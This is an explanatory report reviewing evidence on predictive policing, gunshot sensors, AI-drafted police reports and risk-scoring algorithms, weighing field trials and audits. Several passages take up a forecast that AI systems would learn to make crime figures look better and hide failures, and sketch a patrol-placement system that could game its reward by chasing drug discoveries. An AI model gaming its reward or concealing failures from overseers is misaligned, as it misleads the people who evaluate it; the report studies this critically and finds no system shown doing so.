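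PredPol said that it did not use arrests or drug offences, and its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said its data came from victims themselves. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined forecasts for 38 American law enforcement agencies and found that four had used the software to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice. MacDonald replied that agencies make their own decisions. Experts and police told The Markup that the data also included incidents reported by officers. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that the algorithm used incidents leading to arrests at a housing complex as well as 911 calls. The urn model with both discoveries and victim reports therefore probably describes these agencies better than the one with discoveries alone.

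Other projects avoided much of the problem by choosing their data carefully. The Pittsburgh trial, described in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), selected hot spots using only forecasts of serious violence, such as homicide and robbery, because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are nearby. According to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), an experiment in Philadelphia took its crime data from victims, though its forecasts also used other information, such as demographics and the weather. HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, tried to even out the number of predictions between neighbourhoods.

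It is less clear whether officers recorded more crime because of the forecasts. In the 11 agencies that provided arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. This is some evidence against a strong feedback loop through arrests. But almost none of the agencies provided data on whether officers had gone to the predicted areas, so arrest rates may have stayed the same because the forecasts had little influence on patrols.

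Deterrence would counteract a runaway feedback loop. If patrols prevent burglaries in a square, its recorded burglaries fall and the software ranks it lower, so officers can go elsewhere. Field trials have found mixed effects on crime, so it would be wrong to assume that patrols always or never deter it.

Where a runaway loop driven by drug arrests does develop, it makes the crime figures look worse, whereas Christiano predicted that AI would make them look better. Semsar and colleagues describe research systems that are closer to his concern. These learn where to position patrols by earning a reward when a patrol is present at a crime and a penalty when a crime happens without one. If a force used recorded crime to score such a system, every drug offence its patrols discovered would count as a success. The system could then learn to send officers wherever they would find the most drugs,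 even if this did nothing to make people safer.

Most of this research concerns older software. The National Academies report that many of the first programmes have ended or changed, and that the term "predictive policing" has fallen out of use, though prediction is now common in everyday police systems. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they held in Britain for 30 police officers, community representatives and academics. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping called it a medium risk, to be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks.

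The British government wants a crime map by 2030 that is due to cover knife crime. Police often find illegal knives by searching people, so the records depend heavily on where officers search, as drug records do. Forces could guard against a feedback loop by keeping these discoveries separate from victims' reports and by logging where officers patrol and how many people they search. Without that information, they could not correct for uneven patrols or tell whether a rise in recorded knife offences came from more knives or more searches.

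## Field trials of crime prediction

Simulations depend on assumptions about how officers respond to a forecast and how much crime their patrols deter. In a field trial, officers use the forecasts on patrol, usually in districts or on days that researchers have picked at random. The researchers then compare the crime that follows with crime under the force's ordinary methods. Police forces have run only a few such trials, and most were too small to detect a modest benefit.

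### Shreveport

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial of crime prediction from June to December 2012. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND describe it in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Six districts took part, and a random draw among districts with similar crime rates decided which three would use forecasts. For those three, a statistical model estimated the chance that each block-sized square would have a property crime in the next month. Its inputs included past property crime, vandalism, calls about disorderly conduct, juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole. A map showed squares with a chance of 40% or more in orange or red, and officers working overtime patrolled some of them.

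The three control districts also paid officers overtime to patrol hot spots, but they chose the hot spots from ordinary maps of recent crimes. The trial therefore tested whether forecasts were better than maps, and could not show whether extra patrols reduce crime. Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 offences per district with forecasts and 24 without. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so the plausible effect of using forecasts ranges from roughly 120 fewer property crimes per district to 90 more.

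The districts didn't follow the plan closely either. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree what officers should do in the coloured squares, but the meetings never happened. In two districts under the same command, pairs of officers ignored routine calls, stopped people for minor violations and asked them about local burglaries. In the third, officers patrolled and answered calls, and concentrated on truancy and drugs. Overtime dropped from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to just over 400 in the last four. RAND's researchers also saw officers look at a new map and say they already knew where the hot spots were.

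During the first four months, property crime in the two districts under the same command fell by 35% compared with their control districts. This was statistically significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis that split the results by district and period. The gap between the two groups had also been as wide several times in the previous five years. Even if the fall was real, the way these officers patrolled might have caused it, and the same patrols guided by an ordinary map might have reduced crime as much.

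### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues randomised days instead of districts when they tested an early version of PredPol. On 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013, in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, the software and a crime analyst each chose 20 map squares to patrol per shift. A random draw decided which set the officers received. The two kinds of map looked the same, so officers didn't know which set they were patrolling. This design has one important advantage over Shreveport's, because the same officers and neighbourhoods appear on both sides of the comparison.

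The trial also measured accuracy by comparing the software's predictions with an analyst's. In Kent, England, the comparison ran for 58 days, and no officers acted on either set. In Maidstone, the software's squares contained 9.8% of recorded crimes and the analyst's contained 6.8%. The figures were 6.8% and 4.0% in Sevenoaks, and 4.7% and 2.1% in one Los Angeles division. The software was clearly better at predicting recorded crime, but more than 90% of that crime still happened outside the chosen squares.

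The best-known result, that patrols using the software reduced crime by 7.4%, has much weaker support. It does not come from comparing the software's days with the analysts' days. Mohler and colleagues instead fitted this equation, separately for each kind of day:

crimes in a day = usual number for the division + β × minutes of patrol in the squares

On days when police used the software, β was about −0.00098, so 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of about 58.

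But nobody randomised the patrol minutes. Officers went to the squares when they had time to spare, and they probably had more of it on quiet days. A day with few burglaries could therefore have a lot of patrol time even if the patrols deterred no one. The analysts' days should have the same problem, so the difference between the two values of β is more informative than either alone. On the analysts' days β was about −0.00047. The difference is 0.00051, with a standard error of about 0.00067, so it is far from statistically significant.

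A direct comparison of the days supports the software even less. In Foothill, where officers used each kind of map on 62 days, there were 346 target crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analysts' days. In North Hollywood, the daily average was 8.7 on the software's days and 8.9 on the analysts' days. Both kinds of patrol may have prevented some crime, but there is little sign that the software's patrols prevented more.

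Five of the paper's seven authors held shares in PredPol, and two of them had founded it. The other two authors worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses these interests. They don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to want trials by people with nothing to gain. Some later summaries also overstate the findings. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes, states that the software's advantage over the analysts was statistically significant. Two of PredPol's founders later wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to show an advantage.

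The follow-up paper *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the same random assignment to check whether the software changed who was arrested. It found no significant difference in the shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested on days with and without the software's predictions, either across whole divisions or inside the squares marked for patrol.

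However, officers made about twice as many arrests in the software's squares as in the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues point out that the software's squares also had more crime. In two divisions, arrests per crime were about the same for both methods, and in Foothill they were lower in the software's squares (8.5 per 100 crimes, compared with 14.9 in the analysts').

The Los Angeles comparison is useful evidence that the software did not make the ethnic make-up of arrests much worse than analysts' maps did. It can't show that either method was fair, because it would find no difference if both sent officers too often to the same minority neighbourhoods. It also doesn't refute the simulations of runaway feedback loops. Most of those involved drug offences that officers discover, whereas the Los Angeles software used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually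 report.

### Philadelphia

The Shreveport and Los Angeles trials compared forecasts with the forces' existing ways of choosing hot spots to patrol. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared different ways of acting on forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In one group, commanders told officers at roll call which squares the HunchLab software had picked and asked them to pay attention to those squares when they could. A second group also had a marked car that did little except patrol the squares, and a third had an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes. The fourth group had no access to the software.

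The first phase, in the summer of 2015, covered property crime from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The second, the following winter, covered violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m., after a new random assignment. In each district, HunchLab picked three squares a day, each about the size of a city block. Officers couldn't patrol a single block without driving through the streets around it, so Ratcliffe and colleagues counted crimes in the neighbouring squares too. The table shows recorded crime in these areas compared with the control districts.

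| What officers did | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Heard about the squares at roll call | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Patrolled in a marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Patrolled in an unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For marked cars and property crime, the plausible range ran from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. A 40% fall in the eight hours after the marked cars left came closer to significance but did not reach it. According to the National Academies, Ratcliffe told a later workshop that the 31% amounted to three crimes in three months across three patrolled squares.

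Several things probably made the patrols or the forecasts less effective. The researchers made HunchLab pick squares even in quiet districts and let it vary its choices at random so that officers wouldn't get bored. Researchers who rode along on 101 shifts found that cars spent a good part of each shift elsewhere. Some officers suspected that local people had learned to recognise the unmarked cars.

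CrimeSolutions rates the programme "No Effects" and says such programmes are unlikely to achieve their goals. The rating is understandable, but some of the details behind it are wrong. CrimeSolutions describes the fall in property crime and two of the rises in violent crime as statistically significant, which contradicts the paper. It also gives the fall as 46%, which the paper reports for the eight hours after the patrols. More importantly, failing to find an effect in a trial does not necessarily show that there is none.

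### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a trial gives a statistically significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% or more. RAND calculated that the Shreveport trial's power was only 10% to 30%, and that property crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Philadelphia's figures show why small areas cause this problem. In the five control districts, the areas HunchLab picked had 11, 12, 22, 15 and 8 property crimes during the relevant hours of the first phase, 68 in total. If a researcher compared five districts like these with five others that have patrols, how big would the difference have to be?

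1. The five counts have a standard deviation of 5.3, so the total for five such districts has a standard deviation of 5.3 × √5, or 11.9.
2. The difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of 11.9 × √2, or 16.8.
3. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which here is 33 crimes.

The patrolled areas would therefore need to have about half as much crime as the others. The next table shows how likely this is for patrols of different effectiveness, assuming that districts vary as much with patrols as without them.

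| True reduction in crime | Crimes prevented | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6% |
| 30% | 20 | 23% |
| 50% | 34 | 52% |

The researcher would need about 27 districts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, and Philadelphia has only 22. She would need about 240 in each group to detect a 10% reduction. Ratcliffe and colleagues did somewhat better than this rough calculation suggests, because they grouped similar districts before assigning them and adjusted for the size of the areas. A longer trial would also help, but it would not remove lasting differences between districts.

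Low power also makes positive results misleading. In this example, a reduction has to be at least 48% to be significant. If patrols prevent 10% of crimes, the occasional trial that finds a significant reduction will overstate their effect about fivefold. Shreveport's 35% fall in four months could easily be a similar exaggeration. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see the exaggerated ones.

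So the null results are only weak evidence against a 10% benefit, but they are better evidence against the dramatic benefits that would have justified much of the early enthusiasm.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

The Chicago police used prediction on people instead of places. In 2013 they began using a list of 426 people whom a model had rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model relied on arrest records, including whether people had been arrested alongside someone who was later murdered. The list was meant to let officers warn these people and direct them to help before they were shot. The federal grant that paid for the Shreveport evaluation also paid RAND to study the Chicago police.

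Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood published their results in 2016 in *Predictions put into practice*. The police had not chosen the 426 people on the list at random, so the researchers matched them with similar people who were not on it, a design known as a quasi-experiment. People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to look for suspects after shootings.

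Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. If the people the model picked out were in more danger than their matches, that could have hidden a protective effect, and some of the extra arrests could reflect extra offending. Shootings are also rare even among people at high risk, so low statistical power was a problem here too. But the pattern is worrying, because the goal was to stop people being shot and the clearest change was in arrests, which are much easier for a police department to produce and count.

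The department said the evaluation covered an early version, and it later built larger ones. By 2017 it had scores for nearly 400,000 people. The department stopped using the system in November 2019, and the city's inspector general made this public in January 2020.

### What reviews of the evidence found

Because there have been so few trials, reviewers have had to use much weaker studies. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, searched for studies of place-based prediction published from 2007 to September 2022. They found 161 and rated only six as strong. The other 155 used past data, and 134 of them tested whether an algorithm would have predicted crimes that had already happened. Of those 134, 130 reported favourable results. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to publication bias, since researchers are less likely to submit or publish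 studies of models that predict badly.

"Strong" here means only that someone tried the method in the field. The review also left out systems that rely solely on police crime data, which excludes the Los Angeles trial. The six studies measured success in quite different ways:

| City | Main measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowell, Massachusetts | Calls to the police about crime | 19.8% lower |
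| Indianapolis | Estimated cost of crimes and drug overdoses | Lower |
| Philadelphia | Recorded crime | No significant change |
| Nashville | Fatal and injury traffic crashes | 15.9% and 30.8% lower |
| Cardiff | Hospital admissions and recorded violence | Admissions lower, recorded minor assaults higher |
| Shreveport | Recorded property crime | No significant change |

Lee and colleagues count five of the six as showing some benefit, including Philadelphia, whose result they wrongly describe as significant. Even with that corrected, the count is weak evidence about prediction software. In Lowell, researchers identified 34 hot spots by ranking places on emergency calls and then adjusting the results using officers' knowledge. Half of them, chosen at random, then got responses designed for their particular problems. The Nashville study dealt with traffic and gave no information about a control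 group. Cardiff's partnership shared hospital data about where violence happened, and it probably succeeded more because of this new information than because of any algorithm.

The evidence is much better for the older practice of sending officers to places with a lot of crime. CrimeSolutions rates hot-spot policing in general as effective at reducing overall crime. A force that buys forecasting software and sends more officers to hot spots may well see crime fall, but the extra patrols could explain the whole drop. Ratcliffe was therefore right to say at the workshop that forecasts should be compared with what police already do, though this is a harder test for the software to pass. In Shreveport and Los Angeles, where the control groups patrolled hot spots chosen by existing methods, the software had no clear advantage in reducing crime.

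According to the National Academies' *Moving Forward* (2025), the economist Jens Ludwig argued at the same workshop, held in 2024, that a fall in crime should not be the only measure of success for future systems. He proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to weigh the costs and benefits of police technology. He also proposed collecting better data on what communities think of the police.

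### Recorded crime as a measure of success

The trials in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia all measured success by recorded crime. Patrols can lower this figure by deterring offences and raise it by discovering offences that nobody would have reported.

Suppose an area has 100 assaults a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 50. New patrols then deter 20 assaults. Victims report 40 of the remaining 80, and officers see 10 of the other 40. The police again record 50, so a trial based on police records would find no effect even though assaults had fallen by a fifth. If officers saw 20 of the unreported assaults, recorded assaults would rise by 20% and the patrols would appear to have increased violence.

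Something like this may have happened in Cardiff, where recorded minor assaults rose while hospital admissions fell. It could also have contributed to the higher violent crime figures in Philadelphia, but the control areas there had only 24 violent crimes in three months, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

The problem is much smaller for burglary and theft, which police mostly learn about from victims. Most of the results from the three trials concern property crime, so discovery by police probably didn't distort them much. Falsification is also unlikely to explain the Los Angeles result. Officers there didn't know which map they had, so a habit of downgrading burglaries should have affected both kinds of day equally. Commanders in Shreveport and Philadelphia did know which group they were in, but there is no evidence that any of them altered records.

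If researchers counted crimes only inside the patrolled squares, they would record a burglary as prevented even if the burglar had committed it two streets away instead. Mohler and colleagues avoided this by counting crime across whole divisions. This makes a small effect harder to detect, because the total includes crimes that the patrols could never have reached.

These trials provide little evidence for or against Christiano's forecast, because the software only predicted recorded crime and did not act to reduce it. A relevant trial would have to let a system affect how the public reports crime, then check whether recorded crime and an outside measure rose and fell together. Of the six studies in the review, only the Cardiff study compared police records of violence with hospital admissions.

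Doing the same for a few city blocks would be difficult because outside measures would pick up very few crimes there. Researchers would do better to compare whole cities or large districts over a year or more, using hospital records for violence and insurance claims for burglary and car theft. Departments starting new schemes, such as the pilot that began in Sarasota in 2026, could arrange access to these records at the outset so that evaluators don't have to rely on police figures.

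## Audits of police software in use

Most police software never goes through a field trial. Outsiders learn about its performance largely from records that journalists, inspectors and researchers have obtained. The faults found in these records differ in kind. A model can be inaccurate, its owners can keep such poor records that nobody can tell whether it is accurate, or its designers can conceal mistakes by building it so that they leave no trace. To fit Christiano's forecast, a system would have to learn to hide failures because hiding them earns a better score, and nobody has shown that any of the systems described here did that.

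### Scoring children in Bristol

In 2015 Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police began combining their records on families. The resulting Think Family Database holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026). It includes police intelligence and data on housing status, mental health and free school meals. A police data scientist said he combined the data to get "a lovely risk score for everybody".

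In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess pieced together the history of a police force's crime-prediction programme from hundreds of pages released under public records requests. They counted at least 23 models, including ones that predicted who would commit burglary, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. Wilding reported for Liberty Investigates, whose parent organisation supports a Bristol man's legal challenge to the programme, but the main evidence comes from the force's own data and from a review that two councils commissioned.

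One of the models scored children's risk of sexual exploitation, and another scored their risk of criminal exploitation, in which adults use children to commit crimes. For the first model, the charity Barnardo's supplied data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, which the model used to identify similar children. Such a model can easily miss victims who differ from those already known to the authorities. Gary Davies, who led the project, recalled that most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers.

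The scores later got worse because the police stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on their own. They wanted one model for all five council areas in their territory but couldn't agree data-sharing deals with the other councils. One council worker complained that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. Another said that girls whom staff knew to be exploited did not appear in the results. A third had stopped checking the 30 names on the list because it took too long. By June 2023 the council had dropped both models, which staff had described as "not fit for operational use".

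The reviewers, from the non-profit Social Finance, wanted to test the models but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appear to have kept records of why they stopped using the models. Without these records, nobody can work out how many children had misleading scores. There is no sign that anyone destroyed them to hide the problem.

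Davies says the harm was minimal because staff "didn't understand it and they didn't value it". The council says analytics never replaced professional judgement, and much of what staff told the reviewers supports this. But someone spent a lot of time working through those 30 names, and The Bristol Cable reports that social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first. A child with a wrongly low score could have missed out on help even if people made every final decision.

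### The force's own performance figures

Avon and Somerset Police also released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024. Wilding and Burgess gave them to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision, meaning a high proportion of the people they flagged were flagged wrongly. A burglary model had a precision below 10% for more than three years.

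The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated process had kept testing it on an old file that nobody deleted. If so, the model's mistakes affected no one, and the problem was untidy records. Low precision isn't always a reason to reject a model. If one person in 1,000 commits a burglary, a list on which one in ten does so has 100 times the share of burglars that a random list would. That might be good enough for deciding whom to offer drug treatment, but not for deciding whom to search.

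Avon and Somerset Police published more recent figures in *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025). The table gives the precision and recall of the nine models in use in June 2025. Recall is the share of actual cases that a model flags.

| What the model looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Children who will be victims of violence again | 95% | 94% |
| Children who will commit violence again | 73% | 38% |
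| Adults who will be victims of violence again | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Adults who will commit violence again | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| People who will be victims or go missing again | 90% | 63% |
| People who will reoffend | 76% | 34% |
| Crimes wrongly filed as non-crimes, level 1 | 76% | 25% |
| Crimes wrongly filed as non-crimes, level 2 | 71% | 14% |
| Crimes wrongly filed as non-crimes, level 3 | 57% | 89% |

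The force also gives the reoffending model an accuracy of 99.2%. Together with the precision and recall, this implies that only about 1% of the people in the test reoffended, so a model that flagged nobody would be 99.0% accurate. Among 100,000 people, about 976 would reoffend. The model would flag 331 of them and miss the other 645, and it would also flag 107 people who would not reoffend.

The figures for adult violence seem implausibly good. Violence often depends on an argument or a chance meeting, so any model is unlikely to identify 996 of every 1,000 repeat offenders in advance. Information about the outcome may well have leaked into the data that the model used to predict it.

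The force's figures are also inconsistent. It reports a fourth statistic, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for any set of predictions cannot exceed the square root of precision times recall. For the reoffending model this limit is √(0.755 × 0.339), or 0.51, but the force reports 0.71. The coefficients reported for six of the other eight models also exceed their limits. Averaging over several tests would not explain this. The force may have used different data for different statistics, or miscalculated.

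The last three models in the table search for crimes that staff have wrongly filed as something else. If staff correct the records that these models flag, recorded crime will go up, so a force determined to improve its crime figures would be unlikely to build them. However, two of the three miss most of the cases they are meant to find.

Oversight was thin. *Data science*, a page on Avon and Somerset Police's website, states that a data science ethics group "reviews each product and project". But a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised potential ethical issues. Finding such issues was the group's job. The force did compare average risk scores for white people and people of colour and saw no significant difference. Eticas pointed out that this does not test whether the models discriminate. Two groups can have the same average score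 even if a model wrongly flags one of them far more often.

The force says it updates models or turns them off when it finds problems, and is now looking for an independent party to review them. It has been less open with people whose data it holds. In 2024, John Pegram, who is bringing the legal challenge, asked the force how it was using his data, and it refused to say. It confirmed that he was in its offender app only after he had hired solicitors.

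### Crime forecasts in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. In 2018 the software made 80 predictions a day there. Each was for one type of crime in a 500-foot square during a police shift of just over 11 hours.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compares 23,631 of these predictions with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. The table shows the two largest categories.

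| Type of crime | Predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | About 5,700 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | About 10,100 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

This hit rate makes the software look worse than it was, because Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types during the period. If the software had predicted all of them, with one prediction matching each crime, only 1.4% of its predictions would have been right. It predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%.

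The squares were also tiny. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) concludes that the forecasts were only slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map. A rough calculation suggests that this is unfair to the robbery forecasts:

1. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 squares of the slightly larger size (600 feet across) that The Markup used for matching.
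2. Over 297 days, 139 robberies and aggravated assaults come to about one per 1,000 squares per day.
3. A shift is a little under half a day, so a random square had about a 0.05% chance of such a crime during a shift.

The software's 0.6% is about 12 times better than that. For burglary, the same calculation gives 0.04% for a random square and 0.1% for the software, which is two or three times better.

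The Markup did not test the software against an ordinary hot-spot map, which might have predicted crime just as well. The forecasts would have been of little practical use, since an officer following the robbery predictions would have had to visit about 180 squares for each correct one.

Patrols can also distort a hit rate. If an officer goes to a predicted square and scares off a robber, a correct forecast will be counted as a miss. The Markup therefore left out the 129 predictions whose squares an officer had visited. This made little difference in Plainfield, because officials said that they had never used the software to direct patrols and that those visits were coincidences. In a city that followed its forecasts, however, a hit rate near zero could mean either that the software predicted badly or that patrols prevented the crimes it predicted.

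Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's findings. It planned to close at the end of 2023 and move its customers to SoundThinking, a larger police technology company.

### Where the forecasts sent police

In its 2021 investigation of 38 agencies, The Markup analysed the locations of 5.9 million PredPol crime predictions, which it had found on an unsecured server. The software tended to predict more crimes in neighbourhoods that were poorer and had more Black and Latino residents. A few neighbourhoods had more than 11,000 predictions, while many whiter and richer areas had none for years. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions over 29 months at one low-income housing complex and 154 in a mostly white area four miles away.

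MacDonald, the company's chief executive, replied that the software followed reported crime and directed officers to the people most at risk. The analysis can't show whether he was right, because it lacks an independent measure of crime in each neighbourhood. Differences in reporting probably explain little of the pattern. Nationally, people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less, whereas the gap in Elgin was nearly twentyfold. Most of the Elgin gap must come from something else, such as more crime or more police attention at the complex.

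PredPol's founders calculated in a 2018 paper that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones. They designed a version that spread predictions more evenly but found it less accurate, and the company did not adopt it. MacDonald said the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. But the founders measured accuracy against later crime reports. If those reports exaggerated the differences between neighbourhoods, a forecast closer to actual crime would have scored as less accurate.

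The company did not send the paper to its police customers. MacDonald said it was an independent academic study. The founders had presented it at an engineering conference, but few police chiefs would have come across it.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

SoundThinking's best-known product is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones used to detect gunshots. When an algorithm flags a noise, an employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for it in 2018.

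The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examines 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. Even if every alert with a missing outcome had involved a gun crime, the share would have been about 26%.

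The company says the system is 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). This could be consistent with the Inspector General's figures, because an alert that leads to no evidence may still have been a real shot, for example if someone fired from a car and left before the police arrived. But the 97% is hard to check, because an officer who finds nothing at the scene usually can't tell whether the noise was a gun or a firework.

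The alerts also affected how officers treated people. The Inspector General's staff read a sample of 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but were not linked to an alert in the data. In ten of them, officers gave the large number of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest. The officers in these ten stops were using a count of unverified alerts as a proxy for whether a particular person was carrying a gun.

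The Chicago Office of Inspector General also cites two studies of the sensors' effects. In St. Louis, Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn (2020) found that police responded to 80% more reports of gunshots, with no significant reduction in crime. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2021) found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests across 68 large metropolitan counties. Sensors often cover only part of a county, so the second study could have missed a local benefit.

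Faster response is the most plausible benefit of the sensors, because an alert doesn't depend on anyone calling. But 80% more responses mean more work for the same officers, who may take longer to reach a burglary or a car crash. An evaluation should therefore measure response times for all emergencies, not only for shootings.

The St. Louis study also found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30%. Residents may have called less because they assumed that the police already knew. If a city installed its sensors during a study that used calls per detected gunshot to measure trust in the police, a researcher could easily mistake this fall in calls for a loss of trust.

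### Police reports drafted by AI

In April 2024 Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, released Draft One. Like Mark43's ReportAI, it works from a transcript of body-camera audio. A language model from OpenAI turns the transcript into a draft report, and the officer adds missing details, corrects mistakes and signs the report.

Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested this with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission. Draft One made no significant difference to how long reports took. Reports there had previously taken an average of 55 minutes, so an 82% saving would have been about 45 minutes, well above the 10-minute saving the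 researchers had designed the trial to detect.

That doesn't rule out a saving of a few minutes. Officers also get called away while they write, which makes the timings very noisy. But other evidence also suggests that these tools save little time. According to the EFF, a digital rights organisation, police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after three months because it had not saved much time. Checking the drafts took up much of the time saved by not writing them. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, quotes Adams as saying that in a 2025 study, a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

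Officers' impressions were more favourable. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial. Of those who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time. If forces estimate time savings by asking officers, they could meet targets such as the British government's 6 million hours of freed police time without freeing any.

Faster report writing would be of little use if the reports were wrong. In a later experiment, Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports without telling them which 20 had been drafted with AI. The supervisors could not identify the AI reports and approved both kinds equally often, but they rated the AI reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). This result is suggestive at best, because the researchers tested six qualities and the chance of at least one such result by luck was well above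 4%. The supervisors also had not witnessed the incidents, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed.

In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up a Disney film playing nearby, and Draft One wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Sims's *That time when an AI police report hallucinated* reports that the officer caught the error before filing the report. A wrong name or an invented threat would be much easier to miss.

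To guard against careless checking, Axon's Draft One can insert absurd sentences that officers have to find and delete, and departments can require a minimum amount of editing. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a planted sentence about an alibi "involving a time loop". Such a sentence catches an officer who hasn't read the draft, but not one who skims it. In Warren, Michigan, officers have to write only 10% of each report themselves. According to records obtained for Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025), departments almost always turned such safeguards off.

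Errors are also hard to trace once a report is filed, because the draft disappears when the officer copies the text and closes the window (EFF, 2025). Suppose a report states that a suspect raised his fist, but the video shows that he didn't. The draft would show whether the software or the officer introduced the error. If the software did, it may have made similar mistakes in other reports. Without the draft, a court has only the officer's word about where the error came from, and nobody can count how often the software gets things wrong.

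This comes closer to concealment by design than anything in Bristol or Chicago. Axon did include a notice in its reports that AI had written them, but it told police in Lafayette, Indiana, that they could "easily turn this off", and they did. A captain there wrote that he could almost guarantee that AI-drafted reports had been used in plea deals. People made all of these choices. The language model did not learn to delete its drafts or remove the notice, and it was not rewarded when errors went unnoticed.

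ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that a court commissioner in Arizona released a drink-driving suspect because he could not tell how much of the officer's statement, drafted with Truleo, a rival to Draft One, came from AI. In another case, he gave less weight to a report because it was written with Draft One. He knew to ask in both cases only because the officer had disclosed the use of AI. If police kept each AI draft with the signed report, courts could see what the officer had changed.

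## Audits of health, child protection and benefits systems

Nobody could test Bristol's child exploitation models properly, because their source code had gone missing. Researchers have had much better access to a few systems in health care and child protection, and their work shows how much a model's results depend on the choice of training label. A hospital that wants to find the patients in greatest need could train a model to predict medical bills, emergency visits or the number of illnesses each patient has, and it would help different people depending on which it chose.

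### Medical bills as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the software's inputs, its scores and the label it predicted, which is unusual for outsiders. They cite industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

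The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for its programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling any other patients of theirs who scored above the 55th percentile.

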